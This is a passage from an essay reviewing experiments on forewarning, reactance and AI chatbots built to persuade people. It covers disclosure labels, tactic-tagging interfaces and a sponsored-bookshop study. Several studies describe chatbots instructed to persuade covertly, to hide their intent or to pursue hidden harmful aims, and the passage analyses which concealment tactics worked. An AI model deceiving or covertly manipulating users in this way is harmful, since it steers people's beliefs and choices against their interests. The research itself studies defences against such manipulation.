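Most of these results depend on what people report about themselves minutes after reading something. Studies often measure even persuasion by asking people what they think of the message. *When Visual Communication Backfires* found that people who felt more reactance to images rated the images as less effective, with standardised effects between −.21 and −.52. The strongest of these is more than twice Li and Shi's correlation for anger, but an annoyed person may call a poster ineffective and then do what it recommends. The gap between attitudes and intentions in the sponsorship studies is another reason to be cautious about inferring lost sales or missed vaccinations from annoyed answers. Self-reports can also understate resistance, since a customer may say she is happy to think about it and never come back.

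The typical experiment also involves a single message. Repetition could add up many small effects, and according to Petrova, the researchers behind the health meta-analysis worry that years of bossy advice might make people resist health advice in general. Few studies have tested repeated threats directly. In *The reactive spiral* (2024), people did a writing task that either aroused reactance or was harmless, then read a highly restrictive message on an unrelated matter. The two groups' intentions didn't differ reliably, but the first group felt angrier and more threatened, and a further analysis traced an indirect effect on intentions through those reactions. A customer annoyed by a parking attendant might therefore be slightly more resistant to a salesman afterward. The experiment had only two steps, so it can't show whether irritation would build during a long sales conversation or fade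 as the customer got used to the salesman.

Finally, the experimenter fixes the wording in advance, so someone who reads "you must" on a screen gets the rest of the forceful message even if the first line annoyed them. A salesman who sees a customer fold her arms can drop the subject, apologise for being pushy and ask about her children. The customer can also do things a survey participant can't, such as ask why he wants to know, give him a false figure for her budget, or walk out before he has learned anything useful.

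## Experiments in which people are warned that someone is trying to persuade them

In these experiments, researchers warn some participants and not others that someone will try to persuade them. The warning ensures that participants notice the attempt, as when a friend tells the car customer what the salesman will ask and why. The results are therefore evidence about how much noticing an attempt changes its effect, but not about p, the chance of noticing.

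These experiments assign the warning at random, which avoids the problem that people who notice a persuasion attempt on their own may have been more sceptical from the start. But a warning is also clearer than the signs people usually have to go on. It is explicit and comes from someone with no stake in the outcome, whereas a customer who begins to wonder about a salesman's questions is usually only half sure of his motives.

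### Before and after the speech

Social psychologists have studied forewarnings since the early 1960s. In a typical experiment, a researcher warns some people that they are about to hear a speaker argue against something they believe, and gives others no warning. The results confused researchers for decades. In 1969, the psychologist William McGuire called the effects "frustratingly elusive".

Much of the confusion came from when studies measured opinions. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, separated studies that measured them between the warning and the speech from studies that measured them after the speech. Warned people had already moved toward the speaker's position before the speech, with an effect of d = 0.37 across 20 studies (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.46; d is on essentially the same scale as g). After the speech, they resisted it. Benoit's (1998) earlier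 meta-analysis of 12 studies, which Wood and Quinn summarise, estimated that resistance at r = .18, or about d = 0.37, so the two effects are roughly equal in size and opposite in direction.

People warned that someone will try to persuade them sometimes move toward the speaker's position before hearing the argument. McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that they do this to protect their self-image, because someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by moving toward the other side beforehand. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues thought instead that people move to the middle of the scale to look open-minded. Wood and Quinn compared these explanations using three studies in which the warning named the topic but not the speaker's side. Someone who only wants to look moderate can move to the middle without knowing the side, yet opinions in these studies hardly moved (d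 = 0.11, with a wide interval around zero). That favours the gullibility explanation, though three studies are limited evidence. The early agreement also seems shallow, since opinions in Cialdini's experiments went back to roughly where they had started when the researchers cancelled the speech.

According to reactance theory, a warning that the speaker intends to persuade should threaten people's freedom to hold their opinion and make them hold it more firmly. But before the speech, warnings that announced this intent shifted opinions further toward the speaker's position (d = 0.42) than warnings that gave only the topic and the side (d = 0.22). Wood and Quinn count this against reactance. However, their list of studies shows that seven of the eight that announced the intent also described the coming speech as highly persuasive, compared with one of the eight that did not announce it. The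 description alone might explain the difference, because people have more reason to fear looking gullible when they expect a very persuasive speech.

The resistance that follows the speech seems to come at least partly from preparation. In several studies cited by Wood and Quinn, including Petty and Cacioppo's *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977), people who expected an attack on a view that mattered to them began thinking of counterarguments before it started. They also thought of more support for their own side. They needed to know the topic to do this. People warned only that a speaker intends to persuade them can't prepare arguments before the speech, although the warning can make them listen more critically once it starts. Reactance needs no such preparation, since people can resist being persuaded without knowing the topic. There is a little evidence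 for reactance too. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, people who knew that a speaker intended to persuade them worried more that someone would manipulate their opinions, at least before he spoke.

The difference in timing could mislead a manipulator who learns by measuring a person's opinion. Suppose the friend's warning leads the customer to tell the salesman early on that she probably does need a bigger car. He might take this as progress and press the point, when she has made only a minor concession and is about to become harder to move. To interpret her answer correctly, he would have to know whether she was expecting him to try to persuade her.

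We can learn little else about probing from these studies, because the listeners all heard the same speech and could not respond. The warning also came no more than 15 minutes before the speech. Since 2025, researchers have been able to test warnings conveniently in real conversations by having participants talk to a chatbot that tries to change their minds.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

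In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They chose policies on which chatbots had changed opinions in earlier research. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and argued for the policy with facts and evidence, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot.

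Chance decided what people learned about the chatbot beforehand:

- **No disclosure.** The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- **Identity disclosure.** This group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- **Intent disclosure.** This group saw the same card with more text. They read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was not supposed to tell them so. The card also quoted the instructions word for word. The banner reminded them that the chatbot's job was to change their opinion.

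Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, by 13.1 points with the identity disclosure and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The table gives the statistically adjusted differences between groups. Persuasion and warmth were measured on scales from 0 to 100, and everything else on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Identity disclosure compared with none | Intent disclosure compared with identity disclosure |
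|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Warmth toward the chatbot | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Feeling that the chatbot tried to manipulate them | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Awareness of the persuasion attempt | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Counterarguing | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger | +0.02 | +0.13 |

The identity disclosure produced no statistically reliable differences, but a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore decided in advance to treat any effect on persuasion within 3.7 points of zero as negligible, and then tested for larger ones. The data ruled these out, with a plausible range of about −2 to +2 points.

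The intent disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half and was estimated to reduce it on all 60 policies. The reduction would probably have been larger if everyone had absorbed the disclosure. About 79 per cent of the group could recall it afterwards, and in an exploratory analysis, the estimated reduction among those people was 8.6 points.

The comparison may also well understate the effect of full awareness, because the control group was already partly aware of the persuasion attempt. Without any disclosure, people scored about 4.6 out of 7 on the awareness scale, which is above the midpoint. The experiment therefore compares people who half suspected that the chatbot was trying to persuade them with people who knew it, whereas the formula requires the difference between people who never suspected it and people who knew.

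People who knew the chatbot's purpose did not end the conversation sooner. They sent slightly more messages than the control group, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, and more of them openly disagreed. Phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced" appeared in the messages of 15.5 per cent of this group and about 7 per cent of the others. But everyone had agreed to take part in a study and had to complete two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many people would have closed the window if a campaign had contacted them at home.

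### Why a label saying "AI" adds nothing

The experiment took place in the week before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. This rule requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their identity disclosure to follow it.

People noticed the label, since 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it, but it added nothing they didn't already know. When the researchers asked the control group, who had seen no label, whom they had talked to, 98 per cent said an AI chatbot, and 30 per cent of the group remembered seeing a label. They could already tell it was a chatbot because it produced polished paragraphs full of statistics within seconds.

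This explains the result for chatbots that are easy to recognise. It doesn't show whether a label would protect someone who believed she was talking to a person, but other research suggests that it might not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. They also cite Gallegos and colleagues, who found in 2026 that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In a shopping experiment, "Sponsored" labels also had little effect.

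Knowing whether a speaker is a person or a chatbot tells people little about its purpose. A customer who learns that she is talking to a car dealer's chatbot still doesn't know whether it is meant to find her a suitable car or to clear last year's stock. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the label adds to her agent knowledge but not to her persuasion knowledge, which concerns goals and tactics, so the chatbot's questions still seem innocent to her. Eisend and colleagues' estimates for sponsored content showed the same pattern. A poorer opinion of the brand was associated with understanding the persuasive intent, but hardly at all with recognising an advertisement.

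Article 50 may still be useful for other purposes. Labels could matter on social media, where people often can't tell who or what wrote a post, but the experiment didn't test that. The rule seems to require the half of the disclosure that doesn't protect people from persuasion in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU regulation on political advertising as a better model. It requires advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain the logic of the targeting, but it doesn't cover chatbots.

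### Scrutiny without much anger

In the intertwined model of reactance, anger and negative thoughts rise together. After the intent disclosure, however, counterarguing rose clearly while anger hardly changed. Average anger stayed low, between 1.7 and 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1. The 0.15-point difference from the control group was just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the difference from the identity group was not.

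People who knew the chatbot's purpose looked for flaws in its arguments, thought of contrary information and discounted what it told them, mostly without getting annoyed. This fits persuasion knowledge better than reactance. Petty and Cacioppo's forewarned participants responded in much the same way half a century earlier.

The result doesn't rule out reactance when people discover a persuasion attempt. The chatbot was polite, used no commanding language and discussed policies that people rated as only moderately important, at about 43 out of 100. On Brehm's theory, people might react more angrily on subjects they care deeply about. The researchers also asked about anger and counterarguing only after people had rated the policy for the second time, so some people may have noticed that their opinion hadn't changed and concluded that they must have been arguing back.

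Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did find a sense of threat in an experiment from earlier in 2026, reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that took the opposite position and wanted to talk to them. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human or an AI chatbot. Participants said what they thought of the prospect but did not have the conversation.

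When the campaign announced that it wanted to persuade them, people rated it as a greater threat to their freedom, by 0.87 points out of 7 in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom. Forceful wording produced a difference of only about 0.2 points in the organ donation experiment. The effect may have been larger here because people had chosen issues they cared about deeply, with an average importance above 6 out of 7. But they were also judging a description, and an imagined campaigner may be more threatening than a polite chatbot presenting figures about rail fares. No study has yet measured threat, anger and counterarguing together in a live conversation about an issue people care about deeply.

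The reason people resist affects what a persuader can do about it. If they resist because they feel pushed, the persuader can soften the push, for instance by reminding them that they are free to refuse. If they resist because they are checking the arguments, such reminders should help much less, and the persuader needs arguments that hold up when checked. This checking might even be good for the target, since a warned person who still moves 6 points after looking for flaws may have found some of the chatbot's facts convincing on their merits.

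### A warning that names no one

The intent disclosure has a practical flaw because the persuader has to supply it, and a campaign that hides its purpose is unlikely to do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A school or a newspaper could give a general warning about what chatbots can do without the cooperation of whoever runs them.

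In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about AI persuasion in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In a few sentences, the warning explained that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue selectively. It didn't mention the chatbot that participants were about to use.

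In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with a different model. The chatbot usually argued against the person's initial position. Some people in the second experiment also got a specific warning, which added that the researchers had instructed this chatbot to persuade them and said in which direction.

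Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9 per cent. In the direct comparison, the specific warning reduced attitude change by about as much as the general one (3.50 points compared with 3.23). Each of those figures has an uncertainty of more than 3 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the specific warning. The effect of the general warning was also borderline in this comparison (p = .053), which came from the smaller experiment. The housing experiment provides firmer evidence for that effect.

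Orchinik and Rand's figure of 48 per cent comes from pooling the results as percentages. When they pooled the same results in points on a 100-point scale, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that attitudes moved on average without a warning. The two methods give different weight to topics on which the chatbot achieved a lot and topics on which it achieved little, so "about half" doesn't reliably predict how many points a warning will take off the attitude change. However, some of the 8.42 points probably wasn't persuasion. People who start with extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, even if nobody has talked to them, and the chatbot argued against people's starting positions, so this drift went in the same direction as its arguments. A warning can't reduce the drift, so it may have removed more than a quarter of the persuasion itself.

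If the general warning works nearly as well as the specific one, people seem to need little more than a reminder that a chatbot may be designed to persuade them. They can work out which view it is promoting once it starts arguing. Most adults presumably know that software can serve its owner's interests, so the warning would work by bringing this to mind at the right moment. People in the experiments read it just before the chat, and it might not work if they had read it a month earlier.

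The warning didn't measurably reduce people's trust in AI generally. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. This is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust all chatbots would lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. But the chatbots in these experiments always argued for a side, so nobody has shown that warned people remain as open to a chatbot that tells them something true and useful. Orchinik and Rand name this as a question for further research.

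### Labelling each tactic during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that goes beyond warning people about persuasion by pointing out persuasion tactics during their conversations with a chatbot. They tested it on 488 Americans who asked the chatbot for advice on an everyday subject, such as managing money.

The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim related to the subject. For example, it nudged people who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, claims of scarcity and appeals to authority. Before each reply, it chose which tactic to use, if any. It stopped using a tactic after three uses and backed off when the person resisted. Because it manipulated people covertly and adapted to their responses, it is closer to the salesman than a chatbot that recites evidence for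 a policy is.

All participants began with an unlabelled conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, the group using the DISARM interface saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag then marked each manipulative message, including those already read, as applying emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click a message to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary like a nutrition label showed how many of the replies had used a tactic. The control group talked to the same chatbot without any of these features.

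Before and after the conversation, people rated the truth of a statement that matched the chatbot's aim. Belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 in the control group and by 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less, with the labels. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The reduction is larger than in the other two studies, but that doesn't mean labels on each tactic work better than a single disclosure, because the chatbots, topics and questions all differed. The aim here was also harmful, and someone who learns that an adviser wants to steer her into a bad investment has good reason to disregard the advice altogether. Because people got the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the reduction.

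Few people used the labels to confront the chatbot. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages that the labelled group wrote and found no resistance in about 40 per cent of them. People disputed the content of the advice in 28 per cent and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Much of the resistance therefore didn't show in the messages. A manipulator that adapts to people's replies would have trouble detecting it, because a person who writes "ok thank you, that could be helpful" may have stopped believing the chatbot. Still, people who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further toward its aim, so polite replies didn't always hide resistance.

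In an earlier trial, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used a prototype of the interface with a cruder version of the chatbot. The chatbot was often so overt that people recognised the manipulation themselves and then had little interest in the labels. One participant was only partly aware of it, describing "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The trial is hardly a measurement of p, because the participants were a dozen graduates and students from the researchers' own networks and the prototype also displayed warnings. But it suggests that outside notice helps most when people would otherwise miss the attempt.

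The labels also came from the chatbot's own plan, which ordinary users can't see and in which it recorded its tactic before writing each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately (.35 to .49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance (.01 to .11). If trained people who know the list of tactics disagree about which one is being used, a customer who is also trying to choose a car is unlikely to do better. But she may not need to identify the tactic if a vague sense that someone is steering her is enough to make her careful.

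### The cost to the sponsor

People who received the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, than people who knew only that they were talking to an AI. Both differences were about a third of a point out of 7.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had found the same when people only read about a campaign. Announcing an intention to persuade lowered the acceptability of the contact by 0.50 points in the United States and 0.57 in the United Kingdom, and lowered opinions of the organisation behind it by about 0.4 points in both countries. People also said they would be more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Using an AI chatbot instead of a human lowered acceptability by a similar amount and harmed the organisation's image slightly more, even when the aim was only to inform. So a label that doesn't change how persuasive a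 message is may still make the sponsor less popular. In the live chatbot experiment, however, the identity disclosure did not have this effect, probably because everyone already knew about the AI and the control group had also judged the campaign with that in mind.

People disapproved but did not refuse to talk. Announcing persuasive intent lowered their willingness to take part by about 0.2 points out of 7, a drop that was statistically reliable only in the United Kingdom, and the use of AI made no difference. A manipulator may therefore still get a conversation with a target who knows what is coming. The disapproval matters more to a political party or a car dealer, which wants people to come back and has a reputation to protect, than to a fraudster with a disposable account.

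### Halved but not reversed

In all of these chatbot experiments, people who were warned still moved toward the persuader on average. They moved 6.3 points with the intent disclosure and 3.3 points with the labels on each tactic, and the general warning removed about half of the movement. The warnings produced resistance rather than backfire, even though the notice was explicit and some people read the manipulator's instructions word for word.

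Some people may still have moved away from the chatbot's position. In the DISARM experiment, changes in belief varied so much that, if they were normally distributed, about 44 per cent of people with the labels and 27 per cent of people without them would have ended up further from that position than they began. Much of this movement comes from the imprecision of answering on a slider twice, and nobody can tell from these figures who moved away because of the labels.

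Halving the effect is a more realistic assumption for the protective argument than the invented numbers used so far. Suppose that noticing an adapted pitch halves its effect, and that the persuader could instead use a standard pitch that nobody minds. If the adapted pitch is 10 per cent stronger than the standard one when unnoticed, it is more effective on average only if fewer than about 18 per cent of people notice. If it is 50 per cent stronger, the limit rises to about 67 per cent. If it is more than twice as strong, it is still more effective when everybody notices.

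Warned people might also have reported less change than they experienced. People dislike admitting that a chatbot persuaded them, especially after reading a card warning that it would try. The same fear of seeming gullible that made people in the older studies agree in advance would here make them keep their original answer. The housing experiment is a partial check on this, because its measure of attitude change included choosing which of two charities should get a $100 donation. That is still very different from observing what people buy or how they vote.

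Participants in all of these experiments received the warning on a single occasion. Smith and colleagues, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, caution that people may get used to warnings and stop reacting. Consistent with this, Eisend and colleagues found that labels on sponsored content damaged brands less and less over the years. If a banner appeared above every chatbot, honest or not, people would soon learn nothing from it about the chatbot they were using. Repeated warnings could instead teach people to recognise persuasion tactics without help. No experiment has yet followed the same people through many warned conversations to find out which happens.

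## Experiments in which people must notice the persuasion themselves

To estimate p, the chance that people notice a persuasion attempt on their own, researchers have to try to influence people without announcing it, then find out whether they noticed.

The way researchers measure whether people noticed a persuasion attempt can distort the answer. If they wait for people to mention a suspicion, they miss those who had one but didn't write it down. Asking directly plants the idea, so some people report a suspicion they didn't have at the time. In a good experiment, researchers therefore ask the same question of people who faced little or no persuasion, to see how many report it anyway. They also record what people did, because the share who notice an attempt matters to a persuader only in combination with the attempt's effect.

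### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments that meet most of these conditions. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards, so the choice was real to them. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid out the price instead.)

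The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing blindly would take one 20 per cent of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed five books at a time. One version of the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A labelled version had the same instructions, but people read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products had a "Sponsored" tag beside them. A concealed version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

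| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| The same, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot instead of searching did not by itself reliably change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Giving the chatbot a persuasive aim nearly tripled that share, and the five models didn't differ reliably in how persuasive they were.

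In the last two columns, "reported bias" is the share of people who said afterwards that they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those people then named the books they thought the system had favoured. "Detection accuracy" is the proportion of the named books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for everyone who had reported no bias. A person who felt steered but named the wrong book counts towards reported bias but scores zero for detection accuracy. Reported bias is the better measure of p in the formula, because a customer who feels that the salesman is steering her has noticed the persuasion, even if she can't tell which car he wants to sell.

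However, the share of people who reported bias probably overstates the share who noticed the persuasion. About 11 per cent reported bias even when the system only put some books first. The books they named were sponsored 24 per cent of the time after a search and 38 per cent after a neutral chat, not far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Many of them were probably just suspicious of online shops. People who reported bias after open persuasion named the right books 80 per cent of the time, so most of them had seen something. If 11 per cent would have reported bias anyway, the persuasion itself alerted only about 12 per cent, and p for this chatbot is between 12 and 22 per cent.

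Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the chatbot probing for their preferences. Someone looking for a book expects to say what they like to read, so the chatbot could learn people's tastes while helping them. The openly persuading chatbot then linked sponsored books to the person's stated preferences far more often than other books (a difference of 65 percentage points). The 22.3 per cent who reported bias had noticed a sales pitch, but they had little reason to notice the chatbot collecting material for it, because an honest bookseller would have asked the same questions.

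### The price of concealment

Compared with search, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points, while concealed persuasion raised it by 18.3 points. Hiding the intent therefore reduced the effect by 20.5 points, or 53 per cent.

Whether concealment was worthwhile depends on how much persuasion was lost when people noticed, which the experiment doesn't measure directly. If noticing halved the effect, as warnings roughly did in the political experiments, then the 22.3 per cent of people who noticed reduced the overall effect by 22.3 × ½, or about 11 per cent. The chatbot gained 38.8 points, so it would have gained about 43.7 if nobody had noticed, or about 5 points more. By this estimate, concealment lost the persuader about four times as many points as being noticed did.

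Concealment reduced noticing but didn't eliminate it. The share of people who reported bias fell from 22.3 to 14.6 per cent, which is close to the level for systems that hardly persuaded at all. If noticing halves the persuasive effect, a drop of 7.7 points preserves less than 4 per cent of that effect.

The result would not change much if the halving were wrong. The 61.2 per cent already includes any resistance from people who noticed, so open persuasion did better than concealed persuasion on this choice however strongly they reacted. We can also work out the most that noticing could have reduced the choice of sponsored books. If everyone who reported bias refused every sponsored book, the other 77.7 per cent of people must have chosen sponsored books 78.8 per cent of the time to produce the overall figure of 61.2. If the people who noticed would otherwise have been just as easy to persuade,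 noticing lowered the overall figure by 17.6 points, which is less than the 20.5-point drop from concealment.

A persuader might still prefer to hide the persuasion if being noticed does harm that isn't reflected in which book people choose. For every 100 customers, concealment lost about 20 sponsored choices and prevented about 8 reports of bias. Concealment would therefore benefit the shop only if each person who notices does more harm than 2.7 sponsored choices are worth, for example by complaining or shopping elsewhere. This is conceivable for a bookshop that depends on regular customers, but much less likely for a fraudster.

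Concealment made the models less persuasive because they hid their intent by giving up tactics that worked. Salvi and colleagues had three other models classify the tactics in every persuasive conversation, after checking the method against human judgements. The openly persuading chatbot praised the sponsored books, but it also made the others seem less appealing by adding caveats or describing them flatly in a line or two. Making the alternatives seem less appealing predicted people's choices better than praise did. When concealing its intent, the chatbot described the other books more fairly and tailored its advice to the person only about half as much. Differences in tactics and wording together accounted for over 90 per cent of the gap between the two versions. That figure is only suggestive, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and may have pushed harder with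 people who seemed receptive.

The 53 per cent is therefore how much these models lost by hiding in this particular way. A more skilful persuader might find an equally effective pitch that attracts less attention, and newer models may already be better at this. The comparison is also slightly flawed because the open version ran in January and the concealed one about three weeks later, with separately recruited participants.

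The estimate of how much noticing weakens persuasion has larger weaknesses. The halving comes from experiments on political opinions, and nobody has checked whether it holds for shopping. People also weren't randomly assigned to notice, and if those who noticed were more sceptical to begin with, noticing weakened persuasion even less than the calculation suggests. Finally, each person used the chatbot only once. A customer who notices on her third visit may distrust every later recommendation, as well as those she remembers from the first two visits, and the loss could easily exceed 5 points.

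Noticing at this rate would give people little protection against adapted pitches. If 22.3 per cent of people notice an adapted pitch and noticing halves its effect, the pitch has to be only about 13 per cent stronger than an inoffensive standard one to do better on average.

### Why the label did so little

When the labelled chatbot told people what it was going to do, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book. This was 5.7 points lower than with the unlabelled version, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In contrast, disclosing a chatbot's instructions had halved political persuasion, and even a general warning about AI had removed a good part of it.

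The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Although people had read a warning and seen the tags, only 39.9 per cent reported any bias, 17.6 points more than without the label. If noticing the bias halves its effect, each additional person who notices becomes about 22 points less likely to choose a sponsored book, so the label should have lowered the overall rate by about 4 points (22 × 0.176). The observed drop was 5.7 points. Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, and the plausible range for this difference runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4. The result therefore fits a halving about as well as it fits no effect. The label seems to have done little mainly because it changed few people's minds about whether the chatbot was biased.

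Salvi and colleagues suspect that people understood that some books were sponsored but didn't apply this to the chatbot's advice. Although the tag marked the sponsored book, much of the persuasion was in what the chatbot wrote about the other four. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller knows that someone paid for it to be there, but not that the chatbot gave the next novel a dull description for the same reason. The political disclosure, by contrast, quoted the chatbot's instructions, so people could judge everything it wrote with those instructions in mind.

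Some people may also have understood the label and seen nothing to object to. They might not have called a promotion "bias" when the shop had announced it. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, so someone who wants a thriller loses very little by taking the one the shop wants to sell. Picking one unread book over another, unlike changing one's mind about gun control, doesn't require giving up an opinion. In Friestad and Wright's terms, going along with the chatbot can then be a sensible way of coping.

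The models also occasionally used the label to help persuade people, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. A chatbot can do this because, unlike a printed label, it can reply to users.

### Finding out afterwards

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, told them which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. The second decision shows how people who mostly had not noticed the persuasion respond when they learn about it.

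The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups. With open persuasion, it fell from 37.6 per cent, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The share fell by 3.2 points when the chatbot had only put sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points after a search, though the latter could be chance. People thus seem to have minded the steering more when it came from something they had been talking to.

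Salvi and colleagues describe the fall as reactance, but they didn't measure anger or a felt threat to freedom. Persuasion knowledge is a simpler explanation. Someone who chose a book because the chatbot praised it has less reason to want it once she learns that the chatbot was instructed to praise it, and she can work that out calmly. This is enough to explain her decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether reactance contributed.

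The concealed version did not produce the largest fall, although it should have if concealment made discovery more infuriating. People who had seen labels all along changed their minds as often as people who hadn't. This experiment therefore provides no evidence that hiding persuasion makes a later discovery worse for the persuader. In the sponsored-content studies, labels that appeared after the advertisement did much more harm than earlier ones, but those studies measured opinions of a brand and its message, which people can lower without giving anything up.

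The stakes were also very low. Most people in every group took the dollar even before they learned about the sponsorship, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Someone who values a book at less than a dollar has little reason to be angry that she was steered toward it. The car customer, who may be paying for her choice for five years, might react very differently.

### Why people miss it

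In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied how people judge a salesperson. They argued that people use their persuasion knowledge only once they infer that the salesperson's behaviour may have a persuasive motive. This inference depends on how readily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare, both of which a conversation can reduce.

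When a salesperson's ulterior motive was obvious, even busy customers used their persuasion knowledge. When it was less obvious, busy customers were less likely to use it, and they thought the salesperson was more sincere than unoccupied onlookers did. This puts the target at a disadvantage. A car customer has to answer questions, remember prices and decide what she wants, while a friend sitting beside her only has to listen, so the friend may well notice what the salesman is doing first.

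It also suggests that some experiments overestimate how often people notice persuasion. A participant who reads about a sales conversation on a screen is in the friend's position, and may spot a tactic she would have missed at the dealership. People in the bookshop experiment were closer to the customer's position, since they were comparing books while the chatbot tried to persuade them. They would also have been slow to think of a sales motive, because few people associate one with chatbots. Salvi and colleagues expect people to notice more often as they learn that AI systems may be selling something.

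*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying or telling the truth. Although they were actively looking for deceit, they were right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies but also took 39 per cent of the true statements for lies, so hearing a lie rather than the truth made them only 8 percentage points more likely to suspect one.

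These people knew they were supposed to look for lies. In everyday life, Bond and DePaulo argue, people accept most statements at face value. Experiments also tend to use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, examines the implications of this practice. If only one statement in ten were a lie and people judged as they did in the laboratory, they would correctly suspect about 5 statements in every 100 and wrongly suspect about 35, so only one suspicion in eight would be right. Someone who acted on every suspicion would quarrel with many honest people. It is therefore reasonable for people not to be constantly on guard, although this benefits manipulators.

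Lie detection is only a loose guide to p, though, because a manipulator can persuade without telling a lie that the target could catch. The salesman's question about monthly payments contains nothing false. The openly persuading chatbot seldom made plainly untrue claims about a sponsored book, and much of its effect seems to have come from saying little about the rest.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

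In two other studies, chatbots had hidden aims that could harm the people they advised, which is closer to manipulation than promoting a good book.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people talk through imaginary decisions with a chatbot, some about what to buy and others about how to handle a personal conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation. One chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering people toward a harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim and also a set of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

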